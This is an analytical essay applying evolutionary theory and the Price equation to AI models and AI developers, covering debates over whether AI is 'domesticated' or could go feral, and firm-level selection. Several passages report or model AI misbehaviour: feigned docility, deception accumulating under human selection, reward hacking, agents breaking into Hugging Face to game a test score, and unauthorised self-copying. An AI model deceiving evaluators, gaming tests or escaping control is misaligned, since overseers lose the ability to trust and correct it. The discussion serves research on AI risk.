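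| Source of success | The individual's own traits | Traits, but also price, distribution and habit |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Also from rivals, through distillation, merging and imitation |
| Direction | None | Engineers design variants, and people choose among them |

Boudry and Friederich point out that DNA replication machinery gets about one base in 100,000 wrong, and that proofreading and repair lower the rate in animals and plants to at most about one in ten billion. For a genome of three billion base pairs, this is roughly one new error in every three copies. At that rate, selection can preserve what works, and the rare errors still supply new variation. AI copying is mostly either more or less faithful than this. Copying a weights file introduces no variation, and a successor trained from scratch may share no weights with its predecessor.

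Gradual improvement in a population requires smoothness, meaning that small changes have small effects. Changing one character in a program can stop it from running, so code is poorly suited to gradual evolution. Weights are better suited, since training works by making many tiny adjustments that each reduce the model's error a little. But developers aren't limited to small steps. An engineer who understands why a design fails can replace it with one that no series of slight improvements would have reached. Boudry and Friederich compare this to aircraft design, which combined trial and error with an understanding of aerodynamics.

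Populations at the edge of the space still evolve, but predictions based on the standard cases become unreliable there. Boudry and Friederich's examples of such populations include slime moulds, which have no clear divide between body and reproductive cells, and empires, which grow at different rates without clearly reproducing.

### AI as livestock

Boudry and Friederich use this to argue against Hendrycks's claim that natural selection will make AI selfish. They accept that AI systems vary, inherit traits and succeed unequally. But they object that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include dog breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for selection in the wild. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions as well as selection among wolves does, yet breeders have selected for meekness and obedience, and have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

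Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with breeding. He began with "methodical" selection, in which a breeder has an aim, then discussed "unconscious" selection, in which people keep the animals they like without planning to change the breed, and then turned to selection in nature. Boudry and Friederich say the same algorithm operates in all three cases but favours different traits.

By their test, a population is domesticated if people, rather than the animals, decide which individuals have offspring. House cats are a borderline case, because most of them choose their own mates. AI is firmly domesticated, since developers decide which models to build, copy, release and withdraw. For example, OpenAI built GPT-5, rather than GPT-4 producing it by competing with other models and making slightly different copies of itself.

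Domestication does not necessarily make an animal or an AI system safe. People have bred some dogs for viciousness, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping complete control of their reproduction. Calling AI systems domesticated means only that the breeder's wishes, rather than some general tendency of evolution, determine which traits spread.

One objection is that an AI system that understood how its makers choose could pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system would do this, but reply that the objection assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, each generation would have to be a little more selfish than the last without the designers noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

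The other obvious objection is that competition between firms can produce results that no firm wants. Boudry and Friederich answer with historical examples. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators punish them. The security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped to bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power also became safer under competition. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor, which fails in a few well-understood ways, and that engineers understand models less well than they understand aeroplanes. But they think breeders have always worked with limited understanding, since nobody who bred crops before modern genetics knew how inheritance worked at the molecular level.

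This last comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. Boudry and Friederich mention that breeders' potatoes often turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. Those breeders fully controlled which plants reproduced, but that control did not let them see what else they were selecting.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in *PNAS*. They use the term for AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves evolve (abstract reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*). They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation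 in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasitic programs evolved in it, followed by programs that exploited the parasites.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry equates the breeder scenario with domestication and the ecosystem scenario with going feral, as escaped livestock do. So the two sides start from nearly the same distinction but disagree about whether breeding can keep AI under control.

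*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, contrasts AI development with farming. Farmers bred for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect whether a farmer can control a cow, whereas developers breed for intelligence, which does affect control. The statement adds that imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry responds that people have improved chess computers for decades, until no grandmaster could beat them, without making them harder to control. On this view, a drive for dominance comes from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

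The chess example shows that skill can grow without a wish to dominate, which is a narrower claim than the one Boudry needs. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face had tools and a network, and they escaped their limits in pursuit of a test score. Müller and colleagues' worry about control doesn't require that AI systems want power.

In passages that Boudry quotes, the *PNAS* paper objects that the domestication argument assumes one central breeder, whereas anyone can copy and modify an open model. Hobbyists, competitors and platforms then all shape which variants succeed, which the paper considers more like ecology than husbandry. A firm may select for docility while a platform downstream selects for engagement or for getting past filters. Boudry replies that domestication was nearly always decentralised, with crop varieties shaped by thousands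 of medieval farmers, most of whom had no plan. He adds that a diversity of breeders should make it less likely that all AI converges on a single selfish type, just as dog breeding produced many kinds of dog. If some users breed for manipulation, Boudry blames the users, as one blames tobacco companies for addictive cigarettes.

They also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to rewrite one of them, and tests the new version. The *PNAS* authors see open-ended evolution that is moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people wrote the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. By the criterion of who controls reproduction, Boudry is right about this case. It is less clear how long that criterion will remain informative as systems write more of their own variants, because a person can keep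 the final say over which variants survive while understanding fewer of them.

In July 2026 *PNAS* published a condensed version of Boudry's objections and a reply. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) first invoke the precautionary principle to argue that uncertainty is no reason to delay when the possible harm includes the collapse of society. They then argue that breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, or "phenotype", and such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help them acquire the ability to replicate with heritable variation. They also cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt and exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They say that evolution did not produce these abilities, but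 that the abilities open the way to an ecosystem.

Their best point is about rare failures. If a model fails disastrously on one task in 100,000, a developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of seeing a single failure. If the model then handles a million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times daily. A dog breeder also has trouble detecting the occasional vicious puppy, but doesn't supply copies of that puppy to every buyer.

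In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that phenotypic selection is risky and says that breeders have always had to live with that risk. Boudry argues that banning a technology has victims too, citing Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop whose delay left children blind from vitamin A deficiency. Boudry also denies that AI systems deceive in the biological sense. A moth whose wings mimic something else is deceptive because its genes leave more copies if the trick works. Boudry says a deployed language model only appears to deceive, because its propagation doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

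This is true of a single deployed instance but doubtful for the process that produced it. Training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, including the elaborate cheating that OpenAI reported. A behaviour can spread without benefiting any instance, just as the genes that make worker ants sterile can spread without benefiting the workers.

By this stage the two sides agree on a good deal:

- Both breeding and blind evolution satisfy Lewontin's conditions, and what matters is who controls reproduction.
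- Evolution in the wild could make AI systems selfish and deceptive, and attempts to stamp them out would favour the most resistant.
- Governments should ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

Boudry even thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, by accident or through malice. The remaining dispute is over how close that is, whether selection for intelligence weakens the breeder's control, and how bad the outcome would be. Müller and colleagues list the collapse of human society as a possible outcome. Boudry expects an arms race in which obedient AI would hunt feral AI, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without a catastrophe.

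Neither side says how a regulator would recognise the crossing from one scenario to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose to look for five properties in the whole system around a model:

1. It can start new instances or copies by itself.
2. Its prompts, memories, tools or weights persist and pass to later versions.
3. Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning, merging or self-modification.
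4. Rewards, benchmarks, market success or the avoidance of detection favour some variants.
5. It has access to the outside world, for example through cloud services.

The question is then whether this system can become a lineage. The proposal would require developers to keep records of ancestry and would bar a system from acquiring cloud computing on its own. The agents in the July attack had notes that outlasted individual instances and reached systems outside OpenAI, so a review along these lines would have flagged at least the second and fifth properties.

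### Why fitness need not rise

Even perfect control over who reproduces leaves open whether a population improves. The best-known result on that question is Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, and Harris derives a version of it from the Price equation by taking fitness itself as the trait. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, which gives

change in mean fitness = variance of fitness / mean fitness + average change in fitness from parent to offspring

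The last average gives more weight to parents that leave more offspring. If copying is exact, the last term is zero, and mean fitness never falls because a variance can't be negative. For example, if half the population leaves one copy each and half leaves three, the mean is 2, the variance is 1, and the mean rises by ½ to 2.5 in the next generation. It keeps rising until only the fittest type remains.

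The guarantee disappears when there is appreciable mutation. If the offspring in this example were on average 0.6 less fit than their parents, mean fitness would fall to 1.9. Harris describes a related effect that biologists call survival of the flattest, which experiments on viruses have confirmed. Suppose one type leaves ten offspring, but only a fifth inherit its success and the rest leave none. Another type leaves four offspring, and nine-tenths inherit its success. The first type doubles every generation and the second multiplies by 3.6, so the less fit type wins because its offspring can tolerate mutation.

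Biologists can assume that mutations are small and that a population can mutate back to where it was. Harris thinks neither assumption suits AI systems that design their successors, because a parent and child may have almost nothing in common after one round of redesign. The model therefore replaces mutation with an infinite tree of programs. There is plenty of room for such a tree, since the number of possible programs that fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, although nearly all of them would crash. Each program has a certain probability of designing each of its possible successors, and evolution never returns to an earlier program.

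People don't control what a program designs, but they decide whether to run it. Harris defines a program's fitness as the amount of computing resources that people allocate to its descendants. This is domestication in Boudry and Friederich's sense, with people selecting among the variants that programs design.

In this model, fitness can fall forever. If each program designs exactly one successor, the tree has no branches and there are no alternatives to select from, so fitness can follow any sequence, including one that shrinks towards zero. Harris admits that it seems odd for an AI to design a successor worse than itself, but notes that a temporarily weaker design could be a necessary step towards a better one.

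A quantity Harris calls the lineage exponent decides a program's long-run success. It is the average factor by which the program's line of descendants grows per generation, taken over many generations. More exactly, if *Z*(*s*) is the total size of the line after *s* generations, the exponent is the limit of *Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* grows. This equals the geometric mean, over generations, of the average fitness of the descendants alive in each.

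Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's line is three times as large as B's. B's line overtakes it in the third generation and leads 512 to 3 by the tenth. A's exponent is 1 and B's is 2. Anyone who allocated computing power by current fitness would have favored A.

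An exponent can stay level or fall from parent to child, but it can't rise, because whatever a child's line achieves also counts for the parent's. When every line has a well-defined exponent, evolution becomes a process of elimination. Any branch whose exponent drops below that of the original program eventually shrinks to a negligible share, however well it is doing at the moment. (Exponents don't always exist, since fitness can swing up and down over ever longer periods and never settle to an average.)

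### When fitness reaches its maximum

Harris proves that fitness does converge on the best reachable value if it has an upper bound and the population satisfies a condition Harris calls η-locking. Under η-locking, every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself.

The proof compares growth rates. Say that the best reachable fitness is 2 and η is 10%. Some locked copies will have a fitness close to the best, such as 1.95, and their numbers multiply by 1.95 every generation because all their offspring are identical to them. Unlocked programs have a fitness of at most 2 and lose at least a tenth of their offspring to the locked group, so their numbers multiply by at most 1.8. Locked copies of poor programs also grow slowly. The locked copies of very good programs therefore take over, and the argument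 works for any threshold just below 2.

Under a weaker condition, where every program has probability η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself but there is no locking, the long-run average growth factor is at least η times the best reachable fitness, though the population's mean fitness can keep oscillating. If fitness has no upper bound, even locking may not stop poor programs from reappearing in large numbers, because a new design can be so successful that it vastly outnumbers all the locked copies, while a large fraction of its own children are useless.

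In practice, locking would mean always keeping an old model among the candidates for the next round. Storing its weights, as Anthropic has promised to do with its models, would not be enough, because a locked copy has to keep running and receiving resources in proportion to its fitness. Developers who shut down old models to save money do not meet this condition.

Converging on maximum fitness is only good if fitter programs are also the ones people want. Harris models a program's value to people as partly predictable from its fitness. If the average value at each level of fitness is bounded and changes smoothly, the population's expected value converges to the average value at maximum fitness. This doesn't guarantee safety when a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, because a population can be almost entirely good and still contain such a program.

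### Breeding for deception

Harris then treats fitness as the sum of a part from genuine capability and a part from deceiving the people who evaluate the system. Any level of capability can go with any level of deception, and a deceptive program is no better or worse at designing capable successors. Under bounded fitness and locking, evolution maximises both. If capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 3, the maximum total is 13, which a population can reach only when both are at their highest. An honest system of the same capability has 10/13 of the deceiver's fitness, so its share relative to the deceiver falls by a factor of almost 14 in ten generations.

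In the dispute over domestication, Boudry and Friederich wanted a reason to expect deception to build up over generations while people remain in charge of selection, and Harris's model gives one. Breeders pick the programs that look best to them, and looking good is partly a separate skill from being good, so deception can build up even if no program is selfish at the outset.

The result depends on deception raising a system's fitness, however, and Boudry argues that it doesn't, because laboratories respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining the model. Suppose, using Harris's numbers, that evaluators catch a deceptive system with probability *k* and then give it no computing power. Its average fitness is 13(1 − *k*), which is higher than the honest system's 10 whenever *k* is below about 23%. So Boudry is right if evaluators catch deception more often than that, and otherwise Harris's prediction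 holds. Fairly good evaluators would also remove clumsy deceivers and leave the subtle ones, which would lower *k* over time.

As a remedy, Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgment. That would remove the advantage of fooling people, but Harris grants that it would leave "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the job. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how a test was scored, and an automated test can reward such cheating as readily as a person can reward flattery.

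The model also leaves out a lot, as Harris says. Its programs don't communicate, form coalitions or adjust to people's behaviour, and its one-way tree rules out merging lineages and reusing older systems. Real developers do both, and horizontal transfer would let a deceptive trick spread to lineages that never evolved it.

### Selection, learning and search compared

While Harris asks where designed evolution ends up, Lo and Zhao (2026) compare the speed of three evolutionary mechanisms in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. In Darwinian evolution, individuals keep the behaviour they inherit. In Lamarckian evolution, they also learn and pass on what they learned. In agent-directed evolution, they generate several variants of themselves, keep the best one and learn from there. Lo and Zhao's example of this kind of search is a September 2026 result from OpenAI, in which about 10,000 agents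 built on one another's partial findings for 88 hours. The agents proved, and then checked by computer, that fluids obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity in finite time under smooth external forcing.

In the model, individuals choose between two actions, and a state of the world that everyone shares decides which action succeeds in each generation. Those who choose the other one leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds with probability *p*, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction *p* of its members choose it. A lineage in which a fraction *f* choose it loses the following amount of growth per generation, measured in logarithms:

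*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

Lo and Zhao call this loss "growth regret." If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, lineages that still split evenly have a regret of 0.193, so they grow about 18% more slowly per generation than a lineage that has adapted.

Under Darwinian evolution, the population can improve only as an adapted lineage replaces the others, which takes longer if that lineage starts out rarer. In this example, making it a hundred times rarer adds about 24 generations. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty. The model has no mutation, so if no adapted lineage exists, the population never adapts. Learning removes the seed penalty because the poorly adapted lineage can improve itself.

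Learning isn't always faster, though. With learning, regret falls in the long run at a rate of −2 log(1 − λ), where λ is the fraction of the remaining gap that learning closes in each generation. With selection alone, the rate is twice the initial regret. For the numbers above, learning is faster only if λ exceeds about 17.5%. Slower learning delays the final stage of adaptation because it improves the laggards enough for them to survive, which leaves selection less variation to act on. In the Price equation, the improvement in the transmission term shrinks the selection term.

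Search adds to the rate of learning. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to a maximum that depends on how hard the problem is. If a single variant could close the whole gap, each additional variant still adds speed, but less than the one before, so ten variants add about 2.9 times as much speed as one. If no variant can close more than half the gap, even an unlimited number adds only 2.3 times as much as one. An agent whose experiments use up resources should run more of them when the problem is easy, when each experiment uses few resources, or when the agent is bad at learning by other means.

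Part of this ranking comes from the assumptions that every variant moves in the right direction and that an outside evaluator always knows which one is closest to the target. Lo and Zhao drop the second assumption in their section on safety. If the evaluator has the wrong target, the system keeps improving by the evaluator's measure but converges on the wrong behaviour, even without any deception, and more search only gets it there sooner.

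Natural selection can still correct the error, since it acts on actual results, but it may be slow. Suppose the evaluator's target in the example is 0.6 when the right answer is 0.8. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 halves the system's regret, which makes it a stronger competitor to the lineage that has the right behaviour. If that lineage begins with 1% of the population, it now needs about 50 generations to reach half, compared with about 24 if its rivals had never improved. At the three months to a year per generation that Lo and Zhao assumed in their work on humans and AI, 50 generations would take between 12 and 50 years. Selection also needs such a lineage to exist, and none would if every developer relied on the same faulty evaluator.

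## Firms that develop AI

An AI developer sets the tests, pays for the training runs and decides which models to release, so it is at least part of the environment in which models succeed or fail. Some economists go further and treat firms themselves as evolving. This requires firms to meet Lewontin's conditions, with growth or spin-offs counting as reproduction.

### Routines as the inherited material

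In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared a firm's routines, or settled ways of doing things, to genes. An AI developer's routines might include how many weeks staff test a model before release, or who has the authority to stop a training run. Routines outlast the people who follow them, because newcomers learn them from colleagues. Firms with good routines earn more, invest the profits and grow, and competitors copy their routines, while firms with bad routines shrink or go bankrupt.

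*The Firm as an Interactor* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2004) applies Hull's scheme to firms. Routines and the personal habits behind them are the replicators, and the firm is the interactor, because its success or failure determines which routines persist. Habits spread only indirectly, when one employee acts on a habit and another imitates the action until it becomes habitual. This requires similar behaviour but not similar brains. Distillation copies a model in the same indirect way, by training another model to imitate its outputs.

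This kind of copying loses whatever the behaviour doesn't show. A developer can imitate a competitor's published safety policy without picking up the arguments that made the competitor's staff take it seriously. Imitation also lets a routine succeed or fail independently of the firm that invented it. If every developer adopts a good testing method within a year, the method has been a very successful replicator, but no firm has gained on any other and selection between firms played no part in the method's spread.

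### Two arguments that firms hardly evolve

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, uses the Price equation to argue that competition and scarce resources are not enough for evolution. Corporations compete, fail and occasionally create spin-offs, but much of a corporation's character comes from its senior people, and "CEOs cannot divide themselves by fission". Selection can accumulate only over as many generations as a trait stays recognisable. If each spin-off keeps half of what distinguishes its parent from the average firm, only a sixteenth remains after four generations, so the effects of selection four generations earlier have nearly vanished.

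There have also been few generations of AI firms. By Yudkowsky's figures, a gene that gives a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread. OpenAI was about five years old when some of its former staff founded Anthropic. At one generation every five years, 768 generations would take nearly 4,000 years.

Yudkowsky agrees that incompetent firms go bust, which makes the surviving ones more competent on average. But the same is true of stars. Any star that burns for a long time is more likely to be in the sky tonight, and this does nothing to make future stars burn longer. On this view, people design the complicated features of firms, and bankruptcy adds only a few bits of information about which designs work. (One bit is enough to halve a set of possibilities, so if half of all firms failed in every round, ten rounds would supply ten bits.)

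Gwern Branwen reaches a similar conclusion in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Some firms remain far more efficient than others in the same business for years. If the best could clone themselves, their descendants would have taken over every industry by now. Gwern argues that this has not happened because firms vary and undergo selection but, since they consist of people, cannot replicate. A new division may have none of what made the parent good, and an old firm may even fail to reproduce itself over time, growing sluggish as its founders leave.

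Gwern instead treats bankruptcy as a slow outer check on the faster planning inside a firm. A firm makes millions or billions of decisions before it fails, and the failure doesn't show which of them caused it. Learning this way is very inefficient, but a bankruptcy is hard to dispute, so it eventually stops planners who have been pursuing the wrong target. At an AI developer, internal benchmarks are part of the fast planning, and revenue is part of the slow check.

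Both arguments are about reproduction, but the Price equation doesn't require firms to reproduce. A firm that survives can count as its own descendant, like the apple in the shopper's basket, with its growth as its fitness. Yudkowsky argues persuasively that selection on growth can't build a complicated organisation from scratch, but it can still have large effects. A reader replied under his essay that if one self-copying machine lost its off switch, a single step of selection would let its descendants overrun the rest. Similarly, if the fastest-growing developers were the ones that skipped safety tests, a few years of ordinary growth could give them control of most AI. How much this matters in practice depends on how strongly markets sort firms by their traits, which economists have measured for decades.

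### Splitting growth into selection and learning

Economists who study productivity split an industry's progress into reallocation between firms and change within them. Holm (2014), in *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth*, shows that the most common way of doing this is the Price equation with extra terms for firms that enter or leave. If *s* is a firm's share of the industry and *z* its productivity, then among surviving firms

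change in average *z* = sum of [change in *s* × (old *z* − old average)] + sum of [new *s* × change in *z*]

The calculation works for any trait. Suppose three developers test their models for different lengths of time, and customers drift towards the largest.

| Developer | Share of customers: before, after | Weeks of testing: before, after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large | 50%, 60% | 4, 3 |
| Medium | 30%, 25% | 8, 8 |
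| Small | 20%, 15% | 12, 8 |

Testing of the average customer's model fell from 6.8 weeks to 5.0. Customers' moves between firms account for 0.6 weeks of the fall, and the firms' own cuts account for 1.2. Competition may well have caused both, since the small developer probably cut its tests to keep up. But only the 0.6 weeks is selection between firms. The rest came from firms changing their minds under pressure, and would have happened even if no customer had moved.

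Holm applied the method to nearly the whole Danish private sector, grouping firms by industry so that selection could act on both firms and industries. The figures are in percentage points of growth in output per worker.

| | 1992–1999 | 2000–2010 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total growth | 3.42 | 22.61 |
| Selection between industries | −0.76 | 3.34 |
| Selection between firms in an industry | 2.19 | 4.86 |
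| Change within firms | −0.22 | 6.89 |
| Entry of new firms | 1.18 | 6.28 |
| Exit of old firms | 1.03 | 1.23 |

Selection between firms supplied 64% of the growth in the 1990s and 22% in the following decade. The share also depends on the interval between measurements. Growth from 2000 to 2008 was 16.8%. When Holm compared only the first and last years, selection between firms contributed 4.8 percentage points and change within firms 4.9. When he compared each year with the next and summed the results, selection contributed 17.2 points and change within firms −3.7. Holm attributes the difference to a firm's productivity predicting its growth better over the next year than over the next eight. Comparing two such studies therefore requires checking the intervals they use.

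Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, found much weaker selection among 36,144 manufacturing firms in four countries from the early 2000s to 2007. Reallocation between firms accounted for 10% of productivity growth in the median French industry, 9% in the American one, 6% in the British and −1% in the German, where workers moved, on balance, to less productive firms. Productivity explained only 14% to 19% of the variation in firms' sales growth, and nearly all of that came from recent improvements in productivity rather than long-standing advantages.

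Dosi and colleagues also compared each year with the next, so the interval can't explain the gap between their result and Holm's. Part of the gap probably comes from the formula. A firm that hires many people often has lower output per worker for a while. Holm's version counts the whole dip as change within firms, while Dosi and colleagues' version splits it evenly between selection and change within firms, which makes selection look smaller.

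Other work complicates the idea that markets favour the most efficient firms. *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada* (Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich, 2025) found that investment growth rises with productivity up to a point and then falls, so the most productive firms are not the fastest to expand. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) showed that studies based on revenue mix up two reasons for survival, making things cheaply and making things that people want, and so understate both. *Ownership and Non-Neutral Technological Change* (2026) found that closing overstaffed plants contributed 11% of the improvement in labour productivity in China's state-owned sector between 1999 and 2008, while most of it came from plants that survived.

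Even a weak link between a trait and firms' growth can change the trait's average if firms differ enough in it. Between 2007 and 2010 the correlation between a Danish firm's productivity and its later growth was only 0.03, yet selection accounted for 83% of the change in average productivity in Holm's one-level calculation. This is because the selection term also depends on how much the trait varies, and productivity varied enormously. The same could be true of caution among AI developers, if a few test for months and others hardly at all.

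If markets sort firms this loosely by productivity, which affects profits directly, I wouldn't expect them to sort developers tightly by honesty or care, which customers can hardly see. But "change within firms" also includes developers' selection among their own experimental models. So these results are evidence against firms being strong units of selection, and they are what we would expect if firms were mainly places where models, products and prompts are selected.

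### The developers in 2026

The number of AI developers depends on how they are counted. Perhaps five to ten firms have recently released a model close to the best available, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. Counting every firm that trains its own large language models from scratch gives several dozen.

Many of the newer firms descend from older ones. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Elon Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. The same year, researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris. Black Forest Labs came out of Stability AI. If fitness is measured by the number of daughter firms, OpenAI is among the fittest developers, regardless of its sales. DeepSeek came out of a Chinese hedge fund rather than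 another AI developer.

Few well-known developers have gone bankrupt. More often, a larger company hires a developer's staff without buying the company. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, Amazon hired the founders of Adept, and Google rehired the founders of Character.AI, in each case with a licence for the technology. The smaller companies survived, so a company register would not record the death of any of them, though they had largely stopped competing to build the best models. Mergers also make it harder to count how many developers have disappeared. Google combined its two AI laboratories in 2023, and xAI merged with the social network X in 2025 and became part of SpaceX in 2026.

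Employees also move between existing firms. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, went to Anthropic in August 2024 and to Thinking Machines Lab within months. California, where many of these firms are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Methods also spread between firms, through papers and through what employees know. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and Google's competitors use it too.

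All this movement makes the developers more alike. If each developer replaces a fifth of its practices every year with the industry average, the differences between firms shrink by 20% a year and the variance by 36%. After three years, only about a quarter of the variance is left for selection between firms to act on. Migration between groups had the same effect in Maynard Smith's models.

Spin-offs also complicate inheritance. People often leave a firm because they disagree with it, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreements that included safety. A spin-off may therefore resemble its parent in how it trains models but differ most in the trait that caused the split. The heritability of that trait could be close to zero, or even negative.

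### Luck among a handful of firms

In a small population, some variants spread by luck alone, a process biologists call genetic drift. A standard approximation from population genetics gives the chance that a new variant with a 3% advantage eventually takes over. In a population of 1,000, that chance is about 5.8%, or 58 times the 0.1% chance for a variant with no advantage. In a population of ten, it is about 12.9%, compared with 10% for a variant with no advantage, so seeing a variant take over would be almost no evidence that it was better.

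For the same reason, selection among developers is very hard to detect after the fact. If growth were unrelated to a trait, the correlation between the two across 10,000 firms would typically be within about 0.01 of zero. Across ten firms, it would typically differ from zero by about 0.33 in either direction, ten times the real correlation that Holm found in Denmark.

If three of six developers have a strict release policy, those three will be the fastest-growing by chance one time in 20. The risk of a chance match rises when observers can choose among many traits. With ten unrelated traits, each shared by three of the six firms, there is a 65% chance that at least one perfectly separates the three fastest-growing firms from the three slowest. Commentators who explain a developer's rise by its openness, its founder or its safety culture are in roughly this position.

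Outcomes due to chance are no less important. If one of six firms wins most of the market through an early bet on the right chips, its habits, good or bad, become the industry's. The covariance between those habits and success in the Price equation would be large, but it would be a poor basis for predicting which habits will spread next time. Large differences in capital or state support can have the same effect.

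### Competition and trust

Some research suggests that competition between firms makes people more cooperative. In *The origins of human prosociality*, Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018) report that trust rises among people who work in or move to more competitive industries, live in American states where competition increased, or face stronger competition in a laboratory. They measured trust with a standard survey question about whether most people can be trusted. They interpret the results as evidence for cultural group selection, in which norms spread because the groups that hold them do well.

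Comparisons between industries provide weak evidence, because trusting people might choose certain jobs. State banking reforms provide better evidence. From the early 1980s, states lifted their limits on out-of-state banks at different times, which made credit easier to get and led to more new firms and more closures. Darwinian Business' *cultural group selection in the workplace* (2018), a blog account of the study, reports that trust rose in the years after a state's reform and that the effects lasted about ten years.

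French participants in a laboratory experiment played in pairs. Each received €10 a round and chose how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. A euro put in therefore returned only 75 cents to the person who gave it. Average contributions began at just over €2 and declined. In another version, a pair received its share only if its pot was at least as large as another pair's. Contributions started about twice as high and stayed high for all 19 rounds.

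That result can be explained without selection. Suppose all four players have put in €4 each, so the pairs are tied and every player is due €6. A player who holds back one euro saves €1 but lets the other pair win and loses the €6, so even a perfectly selfish player would contribute. The psychologist Oliver Curry made this objection when the study came out, saying that nearly every theory of cooperation predicts more of it when the rewards are greater. Tim Waring, who studies cultural evolution, replied that human groups can undergo selection quickly because culture transmits their behaviour. But participants changed partners every round, so no pair lasted long enough to pass on its norms. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* describes the same effect in groups that the experimenters reshuffled every round, and attributes it to competition that "aligns individual and group interests".

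In an experiment reported in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (2016), the lowest-earning groups had to stop playing, which is closer to bankruptcy. Cooperation rose there too, but the threat of elimination also gives players a reason to contribute. To isolate the effect of selection, an experimenter would have to remove the losing groups without warning and let new groups learn from the survivors.

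The finding about the states is still interesting, whatever the mechanism, but it is weak evidence about AI. The cooperation in these studies was between colleagues or partners, and in the game its purpose was to beat another pair, so it does not imply goodwill towards competitors or the public. Two competing developers might each have very loyal staff, who may be slower to report a problem to outsiders. The people in the survey were also influenced at work by their upbringing and could change their view of others within a few years, whereas an AI agent's disposition to cooperate comes mostly from its training, which the developer can alter directly. Research on human markets is also divided. *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange* reviews studies in which competition strengthens cooperation by making reputation valuable, and others in which it weakens moral restraint.

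### Firms that somebody could copy

Gwern's objection depends on firms consisting of people. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) considers a firm whose workers and managers are all AI systems. Its owner could copy the best engineer a million times, or copy a whole team that had worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Patel thinks "the unit of replication" would be whichever collection of talent had proved most effective. A copy of the chief executive could review every product, and a central model could absorb what all the copies learned. Patel is only 25% confident that such firms would work roughly this way.

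Yudkowsky's essay ends with a list of what cumulative evolution requires, which is a good test of the idea.

| Requirement | AI developers today | Fully automated firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replication | Occasional spin-offs | An owner could copy the whole workforce |
| Varied traits | Some, shrinking as people and methods move | Little among exact copies |
| Unequal reproduction | A few firms have several daughters, most have none | Owners decide |
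| A lasting link between trait and reproduction | Hard to detect among so few | Depends on what owners and customers reward |
| Faithful inheritance over many generations | Weak | Nearly perfect for weights and notes |
| Frequent births | A few a year | As fast as money and chips allow |
| Many rounds | Three or four at most | Possible |

Patel's firms would fix the worst weaknesses of firms as units of selection, which are inaccurate and slow copying, but exact copying would remove the variation that selection needs. Yudkowsky points out that if designers encrypt the instructions of tiny self-copying machines so that any error scrambles them completely, every working machine is identical and nothing evolves. A thousand clones of one excellent firm would not evolve either until somebody changed some of them, and they would all share its blind spots.

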